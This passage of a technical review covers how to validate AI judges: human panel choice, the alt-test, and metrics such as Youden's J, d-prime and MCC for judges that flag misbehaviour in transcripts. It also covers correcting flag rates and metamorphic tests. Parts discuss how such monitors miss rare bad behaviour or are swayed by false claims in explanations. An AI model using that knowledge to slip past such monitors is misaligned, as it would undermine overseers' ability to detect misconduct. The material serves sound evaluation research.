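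Some of those judges had appeared to beat people on the most disputed items. Part of this advantage comes from how researchers select the items. They call an item disputed when the panel's ratings of it diverge, which guarantees low agreement within the panel but doesn't restrict the judge in the same way. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person who had played no part in the selection, that person also seemed to beat the panel on disputed summaries of computer code.

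### Two reliable panels that measure different things

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and calculated how well its ratings correlated with the experts' average rating and with the crowdworkers'.

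| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge agrees reasonably well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each of them predicted the others' ratings fairly well. A weak judge does not explain the result either, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Increasing the judge model's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05.

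Researchers often correct such correlations for rater noise. Random error in people's ratings lowers the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach, so the correction divides by the highest correlation that the noise allows:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the panel's average)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between the panel's average and the average of another panel of the same size and kind. If single raters correlate at r with one another, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For coherence, r was 0.559 among the experts and 0.493 among the crowdworkers. The reliability was therefore 0.79 for three experts and 0.83 for five crowdworkers, so the judge's correlation could be at most 0.89 with the experts and 0.91 with the crowd. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64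 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03.

The corrected figure estimates how well the judge would match the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. If those raters are measuring the wrong thing, adding more of them makes the average more precise but does not fix that. The correction also assumes that raters make independent errors. The experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again, and alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of their apparent reliability may therefore come from influencing one another.

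Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's ratings vary with what the researchers want to compare. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the source article. This is a reason to prefer the experts when ranking summarisation systems. It does not prove the experts right, because a panel that simply liked long summaries would also separate the systems.

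This is one dataset, but crowdworkers differ from other human coders elsewhere too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both groups with language models on texts from 14 papers. The average alpha with the other human coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers. Anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say who the humans were and why their ratings suit the purpose.

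### Items with more than one defensible verdict

Even a well-chosen rater may think an item has two reasonable verdicts. A comment might be toxic if read as an insult but harmless if read as a joke between friends, with nothing in the text or the instructions to settle which reading applies. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies still make raters choose one verdict, which hides the difference between a rater who is sure and one who thinks both are reasonable.

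This can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic and 20 could be either. When people have to choose, they call all the ambiguous comments harmless. Judge X agrees with the people about which comments are harmless, toxic or ambiguous, but it calls the ambiguous ones toxic, so it matches only 80 of their verdicts. Judge Y calls the ambiguous comments harmless, but it also calls half of the clearly toxic ones harmless. It matches 90 verdicts, so it scores higher, even though all ten of its mismatches are real mistakes and none of Judge X's are.

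Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than those chosen by the researchers' own method. The 30% gap comes from a toxicity task, where forced-choice agreement ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small was the best of the eight at reproducing the decisions that followed from people's full sets of reasonable verdicts.

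Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They also prove that, under their model of how people rate, researchers cannot recover these sets of verdicts from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to resolve every ambiguous case. A simpler alternative for yes-or-no questions is to offer a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Whoever uses the judge can then decide what to do with ambiguous items. A moderator might remove them all, while a researcher might count them separately.

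Allowing several verdicts would probably not have reconciled the psychiatrists, because Raters A and C each had a definite view of what a reply must say. This approach also does not settle who should decide which verdicts are reasonable.

### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers only need to know whether a model could take the place of one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a test for this, usually called the alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test requires at least three human raters, and they recommend using between 50 and 100 items.

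The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with the left-out person. The model's score against that person is the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's. The person's score against the model is calculated the same way, so ties count for both.

With three people and yes-or-no verdicts, only two situations produce a difference. The model does worse when all three people agree and it gives the other verdict. It does better when the left-out person disagrees with the other two and the model matches them. Here is an invented example with 100 items:

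| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items where the model does worse | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Items where the model does better | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Model's score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Person's score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The test then subtracts a margin from the person's score, because human ratings cost more, and checks whether the model's score is significantly higher than the result. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests. The recommended margin for skilled annotators is 0.15. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used it to test a judge against three graduate students.

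The model in the example beats all three people with a margin of 0.15 but none of them without a margin, because even its small lead over Cara could be due to chance. The result depends on how much accuracy the researchers would give up to save money, so they should justify the margin and also report the result for a smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. A pass shows that a model can stand in for a typical member of that panel, but not that the panel measures the right thing.

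A useless judge can also pass the test when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose three people each have the Sensitive judge's error rates and make independent errors. They rate 100 transcripts, of which 10 are bad, and the Constant judge labels every transcript good. On average, there are about 7.4 transcripts that all three people flag, and the Constant judge does worse than each person on those. But each person also flags about 7.4 transcripts that neither of the others flags, nearly all of them good, and the Constant judge does better on those. It therefore ties with each person on average, and with a margin of 0.15 it would usually pass the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for data in which one label dominates, and anyone looking for rare misbehaviour should use it.

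A similar problem appears in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. A panel of model verdicts was right about 94.9% of the pairs, compared with 86.9% for one person. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the person found 47%. The best model did about as well overall as one person but worse than a panel of three people, so matching a single annotator is a low standard where researchers would normally use several.

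### How many items need several human labels

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, and many datasets do not meet this condition. Crowdworkers may stop after a few items, and some published datasets do not record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet the condition. Its test needs at least three human labels per item, but the people who provide them can differ from item to item.

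It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the model's. The model passes if the panel's alpha stays about as high with the model's labels as without them. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth.

Because alpha corrects for chance, this test rejects the Constant judge in the example above. The three people have an alpha of 0.39. Replacing one of their labels with the Constant judge's lowers it to 0.15, a drop of 0.24, and the test allows a drop of only 0.06.

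About 100 items with several human labels each were often enough for the test, both in simulations and for models that passed with 300 items. The remaining items need no human labels. Across the 20 datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations when each used its best prompt, so even a capable model needs checking on each new task.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement between people for a model to preserve. The psychiatrists' pooled alpha was 0.147, so their ratings would not qualify however many replies they scored. *EUDAIMONIA* and *Beyond Social Pressure* compared people's labels on 90 and 30 items respectively, but each item had only two labels and both replacement tests need at least three.

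Researchers can also keep some human ratings in the main study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a model rates every item and people rate a subsample. People rate more of the kinds of items on which the model predicts human ratings poorly.

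## Discrimination: separating good from bad when the right answer is known

When researchers know the right answer, for instance because they planted the fault themselves, they can count an evaluator's errors directly, so disagreement among people matters less. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) lists four things to report about an AI judge and notes that only one, its error rates against correct labels, describes the judge itself. These are the miss rate (1 − TPR), which is how often the judge wrongly accepts items, and the false-alarm rate (FPR), which is how often it wrongly rejects them.

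Ranking judges by two rates is awkward because a judge that catches more bad items often raises more false alarms too. Several measures therefore combine the rates. Some describe how well a judge can tell good items from bad, regardless of its threshold, and others describe how well it does so at the threshold it uses.

### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

The simplest combination is a subtraction:

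J = TPR − FPR

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the statistic J in 1884 as a measure of successful prediction, and W. J. Youden proposed it again in 1950 for diagnostic tests. A judge that flags at random has a J of 0, because it flags the same share of good items as of bad ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a negative J means the judge flags a larger share of good items than of bad ones.

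Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good items that it passes. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. For the Constant, Cautious and Sensitive judges, J is 0, 0.49 and 0.80, and balanced accuracy is 0.50, 0.745 and 0.90.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) squares J to get a "spammer score" for crowdworkers. It defines a spammer as someone whose labels do not depend on the true ones, whether that person clicks at random or always gives the same answer. A spammer's verdict therefore does not change the odds that an item is bad. Despite its name, the score is low for spammers and high for good annotators. It is 0 for the Constant judge, 0.24 for the Cautious judge and 0.64 for the Sensitive judge.

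Because of the squaring, a J of −0.80 also scores 0.64. This makes sense for a worker who misread the instructions and swapped the two labels, since anyone who notices can swap them back. An AI judge's labels can also end up swapped if the prompt asks whether a reply is safe and the software reads "yes" as a flag. Raykar and Yu also extend the score to more than two labels, where an annotator scores 0 if they give the same mix of labels for every true category.

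J does not change with prevalence as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. Cohen's kappa does change. If x is the prevalence and y is the share of items that the judge flags, kappa against correct labels is:

kappa = 2x(1 − x) × J / (x(1 − y) + y(1 − x))

When half of the items are bad, this reduces to J. The two move apart as bad items become rare:

| Prevalence | Cautious: J | Cautious: kappa | Sensitive: J | Sensitive: kappa |
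|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the Sensitive judge flags 108 of every 1,000 transcripts, and only 9 of those are bad. The Cautious judge flags about 15, of which 5 are bad. These false alarms lower kappa, while J measures them only as a share of the good transcripts.

### Ability and threshold

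J measures a judge's performance at one threshold. To measure performance at other thresholds, researchers need scores instead of verdicts. Suppose a judge gives suspicion scores of 9 and 6 to two bad transcripts, and 7, 3 and 2 to three good ones. If it flags everything that scores at least 9, its TPR is 0.50, its FPR is 0 and its J is 0.50. If it flags everything that scores at least 6, its TPR is 1, its FPR is 0.33 and its J is 0.67. If it flags everything that scores at least 2, it flags all five transcripts, so its TPR and FPR are both 1 and its J is 0.

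The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. Guessing produces the diagonal line, and J is the height of a point above that line. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half, so a judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. In the example, the bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

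A judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts provides a single point on the ROC curve. Raykar and Yu point out that joining this point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area equal to balanced accuracy. An "AUC" calculated from such verdicts is therefore just balanced accuracy and does not measure performance at other thresholds.

Signal detection theory fills in the rest of the curve by making an assumption. Radar engineers developed the theory, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. It treats each item as producing some amount of evidence that it is bad. Good and bad items each have a bell-shaped distribution of evidence, and the judge flags whatever lies above its threshold. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026),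 which applies the theory to language models that decide whether to act, gives the usual formulas:

d-prime = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × (z(TPR) + z(FPR))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. The threshold, c, is 0 midway between the two distributions and positive when the judge needs more evidence than that. If both distributions have the same spread, the AUC is the share of the standard bell curve below d-prime / √2.

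| | Constant | Cautious | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| d-prime | undefined | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| Threshold c | infinite | 1.16 | 0 |
| AUC implied by d-prime | undefined | 0.950 | 0.965 |

The Cautious and Sensitive judges have very different J scores but similar d-prime. With its threshold at the midpoint, the Cautious judge would catch 88% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 12% of good ones. Its J would rise from 0.49 to about 0.76, close to the Sensitive judge's 0.80. A developer who wants to improve the Cautious judge's J should therefore try changing its instructions before paying for a more capable model.

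The Constant judge passes everything, as would a judge with no ability to tell good from bad or a very able judge with an extreme threshold. Its pass/fail verdicts cannot show which kind it is, so it has no d-prime. Graded scores could distinguish the two.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption of equal spread on three small language models that answered factual questions. It measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The distributions for right and wrong answers had different spreads in all 42 conditions, and the ratio between the spreads ranged from about 0.5 to just under 0.9. These models were not judging anyone else's work, so this is only indirect evidence about AI judges. But if the evidence for good transcripts were 0.6 times as spread out as the evidence for bad ones, the Cautious and Sensitive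 judges would differ in ability as well as in threshold. The Cautious judge's verdicts would imply an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the Sensitive judge. At an FPR of 10%, the Cautious judge would catch 73% of bad transcripts, instead of the 85% implied by equal spread.

A version of d-prime that allows for unequal spread can still rank models differently from the AUC. Using such a version, Cacioli concludes that Mistral 7B separated right from wrong answers better than Llama 3 8B (1.97 against 1.39). The AUCs, calculated directly from the scores, are in the opposite order (0.713 against 0.773). Cacioli advises caution about the Mistral estimates and found the AUC more robust, so the AUC is probably the better guide. Collecting graded scores and calculating the AUC from them is safer than inferring it from one pair of error rates.

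Researchers also cannot rely on a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to move only the threshold. In Cacioli's experiments, raising the temperature shifted the threshold but also changed the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest settings.

### Judges that reject too much

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used d-prime to study five AI judges that checked restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The judge saw four candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or failed exactly one. When the recommendation was faulty, one of the reviews always showed why. The researchers varied the assistant's explanation of its choice, from none at all to eight steps that included a false claim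 to have double-checked the failed criterion.

Such an explanation made the judges more likely to call a recommendation flawed. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the judges caught about 99% of flawed recommendations without an explanation and 100% with the longest one, while their false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and J fell from 0.60 to 0.40, but d-prime rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges were as able as before and that only their threshold had moved.

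The data for the five judges together fit this explanation, but the data for the worst-affected judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, are inconclusive. Its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, so it rejected nearly everything. Chen and colleagues write that d-prime did not collapse, but their published thresholds and false-alarm rates imply that it fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. That fall is hard to interpret because the judge caught every flawed recommendation in both conditions. The z-score of a 100% hit rate is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating d-prime, and the result then depends on the number of items. With only 57 flawed recommendations per condition, the results could look the same whether the judge had lost ability or merely become stricter. Testing it on flawed recommendations that are harder to spot would help distinguish the two.

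Qwen3-Next's stated confidence did not help identify its errors either. On a scale of 0 to 100, its confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another judge, Gemma 3 27B, was less confident when it was wrong (75.6) than when it was right (91.3).

About 60% of the reasons judges gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut Qwen3-Next's false alarms with the longest explanation from 96% to 65%. Chen and colleagues treat this mainly as a change of threshold, but the names also gave the judges information they needed to tell good recommendations from bad ones, so they probably became better at doing so. Without the names, the false alarms of two Claude models were much steadier, rising from 22% to 30% and from 26% to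 37%.

### Judges that accept too much

Other AI judges have the opposite fault. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then to judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

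High accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, which is less often than a judge that accepts everything (92.5%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and accepts 96% of valid feedback. Both have a d-prime of about 1.07, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was mostly stricter than such a judge, not better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

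The judges' ability was also low. With a d-prime of 1.07 and equal spread, no threshold gives a J above about 0.41. If such a judge were told to be stricter, it would catch more invalid feedback but would soon reject a lot of valid feedback too.

Combining the judges' votes helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, which corresponds to a d-prime of 1.2. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any judge, so no rule that required at least one objection could have caught it.

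This study covers a single task and models released up to 2025. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, it suggests that AI judges are not consistently lenient or strict. Most judges in this study accepted bad feedback, while those in the restaurant study caught almost every fault but also rejected much good work. Developers therefore need to measure both error rates on their own task.

### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

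Developers often use a judge to compare models, for example by how often each one lies. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that they should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. The argument starts from the equation for a judge's flag rate, which is shorter when written with J:

y = FPR + J × x

The difference between two models' flag rates is J times the difference between their true prevalences. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of transcripts and another in 20%, a difference of 10 points. The Sensitive judge flags 18% and 26%, a difference of 8 points. The Cautious judge flags 5.9% and 10.8%, a difference of 4.9 points. The Constant judge flags both models at the same rate.

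Collot and colleagues add that a measure for choosing judges should not depend on how many bad items the labelled set contains, or on which class the researchers call positive. It should also reflect performance on both good and bad items. Accuracy does not meet these requirements, as the Constant judge's 90% shows. F1, a popular measure that combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, ignores the good items that a judge correctly passes. Kappa depends on prevalence, and Collot and colleagues see no need for kappa's correction for chance when the true labels are known.

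They illustrate the argument with two cases from their own work, each with 1,000 labelled items:

| | Case 1: Judge A | Case 1: Judge B | Case 2: Judge A | Case 2: Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Good items wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 20 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

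In both cases, Judge B has higher accuracy but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call Judge A the correct choice each time, but they do not report how well either judge went on to rank models, so the cases do not test this claim.

Their simulation tested this in 100,000 scenarios. In each, three judges with random error rates assessed five models whose prevalence of bad behaviour was between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The simulation then used each measure to pick a judge, based on a separate labelled set.

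| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| F1 averaged over both classes | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The advantage is larger than the paper's main text suggests. The text says that choosing by accuracy or F1 leads to 30% to 50% more ranking error, but in these figures the loss is twice as large with accuracy and nearly three times as large with F1. Accuracy did especially badly when the labelled set contained few bad items. Labelling more than one or two thousand items made little difference.

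The simulated judges were not very realistic, however. Each judge's TPR and FPR were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. In seven out of eight scenarios, at least one of the three candidates was worse than guessing. A developer is more likely to choose between several decent judges with different thresholds, and the simulation is less informative about that choice. The simulation also left out the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure that follows from taking sampling noise into account.

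### Sampling noise and the Matthews correlation

J determines how much of a true difference appears in the flag rates. The chance of detecting it also depends on random variation, which differs between judges. With n transcripts, the standard error of a flag rate y is √(y(1 − y) / n), so a judge that flags very few transcripts produces less noise. For a given n, the power to detect a small difference therefore increases with J / √(y(1 − y)).

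Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts and another in 2%, and a judge reads 10,000 transcripts from each. The Sensitive judge flags 10.8% and 11.6%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, which is 1.8 times its standard error. The Cautious judge flags 1.49% and 1.98%, a smaller difference of 0.49 points, but 2.7 times its standard error. The Cautious judge therefore has about a 76% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, compared with about 43% for the Sensitive judge, even though the Sensitive judge has a much higher J.

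The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) captures this. It is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and true labels when both are coded as 0 and 1. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how it relates to J:

MCC = J × √(x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y)))

At a given prevalence, x(1 − x) is the same for every judge, so a judge with a higher MCC has more power to detect a small difference. When 10% of transcripts are bad, the Cautious and Sensitive judges both have an MCC of about 0.62. Its square is about 0.39, which means that for detecting a small difference, 1,000 transcripts read by either judge are worth about as much as 390 with perfect labels. The Sensitive judge has the higher MCC when half of the transcripts are bad (0.80 against 0.56), and the Cautious judge has the higher MCC when 1% are bad (0.40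 against 0.26).

By this standard, Collot and colleagues' Judge A was not clearly the right choice in either case. In Case 1, the two judges have almost the same MCC, 0.427 for Judge A and 0.423 for Judge B. In Case 2, the MCC is 0.35 for Judge A and 0.41 for Judge B, so Judge A would need about a third more items to detect the same small difference. Judge B may even be better at telling good items from bad. It raised no false alarms on 800 good items, and even if its true FPR were 0.4%, about the highest rate compatible with that result, its d-prime would be 1.8, compared with 1.3 for Judge A.

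Chicco and colleagues prefer the MCC to balanced accuracy because it is high only when a judge classifies both good and bad items well and both kinds of verdict are mostly correct. They also warn that prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary. For example, a medical data set may contain as many healthy people as the researchers chose to recruit. Chicco and colleagues say it might be best to ignore the MCC in that case. Prevalence is also arbitrary in a set of transcripts where researchers have made half of the items bad. The Sensitive judge would win easily on such a set but do worse in a deployment where bad behaviour is rare.

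The developer can measure the TPR and FPR on the labelled set, then calculate the MCC for the prevalence they expect. Calculating J doesn't require an estimate of prevalence, which is an advantage when prevalence is unknown or varies widely between models.

### Correcting the measured prevalence

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction that recovered the true 10% from the Cautious and Sensitive judges' flag rates. Written with J, it is:

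estimated prevalence = (y − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests. It restores the size of a difference that a low J has shrunk, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor. In practice, the error rates are also estimates, from a calibration set of items with known labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance. For n transcripts, and a calibration set of b bad and g good ones, it is approximately:

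variance = (y(1 − y)/n + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/b + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/g) / J²

If the error rates were known exactly, either the Cautious or the Sensitive judge could estimate the 10% prevalence in the 1,000 transcripts to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence. When the error rates are estimated from a calibration set of 100 bad and 100 good transcripts, the margin grows to 5.1 points for the Cautious judge and 7.3 for the Sensitive one. Most of the Sensitive judge's margin comes from uncertainty about its FPR, since 90% of the transcripts are good and a small error in the FPR affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the calibration labels unevenly. For the Sensitive judge, their rule would use about 36 bad and 164 good transcripts, which reduces the margin to 6.1 points.

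The judge may not be worth using here. By labelling 200 randomly chosen transcripts, people could estimate the prevalence to within 4.2 points without it. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labelling alone for the same number of human labels. To do so, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must have a J of at least 0.71. Even at a J of 0.80, the Sensitive judge's value, the prevalence has to be between 17% and 83%.

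None of the seven AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, reached this standard. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The same judge did reach the standard on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

A calibration set is more useful if developers can reuse it for many models. Jain and colleagues did something similar with their 14 judges. They fitted the flag-rate equation to all the judges and models at once, using human labels for five of the models, then estimated how much of the sixth model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule.

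### When error rates change between models

Reusing a calibration set is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new items. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the prevalence changes, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for J relies on the same condition. The condition fails when one model's bad behaviour is harder to detect than another's.

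*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which correcting for a judge's errors made the estimate worse. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

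J also matters for this kind of error, which the argument from sampling noise leaves out. If a judge's true FPR is higher than the assumed one by e, the estimated prevalence is too high by e(1 − x) / J. At a prevalence of 10%, an FPR that is 2 points higher than assumed adds 2.3 points to the Sensitive judge's estimate and 3.7 to the Cautious judge's. Reading more transcripts does not reduce this bias. However, an error of 2 points may be less likely for the Cautious judge, because it would triple that judge's FPR of 1%.

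Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes the false assumption but needs more labels. In the biology comparison, it gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. A different estimator, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample of each model's own output and adjusts that share according to how the judge's verdicts on the full set differ from those on the sample. When the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts little weight. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

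It is sensible to check that J is similar for both models, but a comparison that passes this check can still be unfair. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

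## Tests that plant known good and bad behaviour

Measuring a judge's error rates takes many correctly labelled items, and human labels are expensive and often disputed. Researchers can avoid most of that labelling by making the items themselves. They change an answer in a way that should, or should not, alter the verdict, and then check whether the judge responds correctly. They can also plant a behaviour in a whole model, such as by instructing it to flatter users, and test whether the judge can tell its conversations from an ordinary model's.

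### When verdicts should stay put and when they should move

The idea comes from software engineering. A tester who doesn't know what a program should output may still know how the output should change when the input changes. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), this approach was introduced in 1998 as "metamorphic testing", and a tool called CheckList brought it to language software in 2020.

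Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply it to AI judges and define two quantities:

S = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Whether an edit counts as preserving meaning depends on the criterion being judged. For example, making a sentence more formal should affect a verdict on its tone but not on its accuracy.

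The Constant judge has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so it would get full marks on a test of stability alone. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. S + R − 1 separates a valid judge from these two useless ones, because it is 0 for both of them and 1 for a perfect judge. It is Youden's J for the task of noticing a change, with R as the TPR and 1 − S as the FPR. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore goes too far when it argues that no single number can make this separation.

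Suppose the Cautious and Sensitive judges see edited copies of good transcripts, and their errors on the copies are independent of their errors on the originals. The Sensitive judge would keep its verdict on 82% of the copies that are still good and change it on 82% of the copies that have become bad. The Cautious judge would keep its verdict on 98% of the good copies and change it on 50% of the bad ones.

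To calculate S and R, researchers need to know only whether the edit changes the right verdict, not what the right verdict on the original is. A judge with its two labels swapped could therefore score 1 on both. When researchers do know the right verdict, they should also compare the judge's verdicts with it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims widened them, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made them more definite, for example by deleting "may". Three people decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. With each judge's threshold set so that S was at least 0.90, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the lowest (0.093). Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time. Most of the seven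 were small, cheap models, so stronger judges may do better.

Researchers can also keep the answer the same and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics, did this for 1,000 health conversations. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma wrote the replies and 32.2% when LLaMA did. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Even if some reversals were faulty, the judge seems to have relied heavily on something other than the rubric.

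### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

RAND, a non-profit research organization in the United States, has released free software that runs both kinds of test. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it works. The software loads a sample of responses from a benchmark along with their correct labels. A language model then rewrites the responses, a second model can check the results, and people can accept, correct or reject each one. Finally, the judge scores the new items, and the software reports how often its verdict matches the expected one. The main tests are:

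- Label flip: the model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses, while keeping the topic and structure.
- Format: the model adds or removes blank lines, spaces or indentation and leaves the words alone.
- Paraphrase: the model changes the wording but keeps the meaning.
- Length: the model writes a longer version with more explanation, or a shorter one.
- Repeated runs: the judge sees the same item several times.

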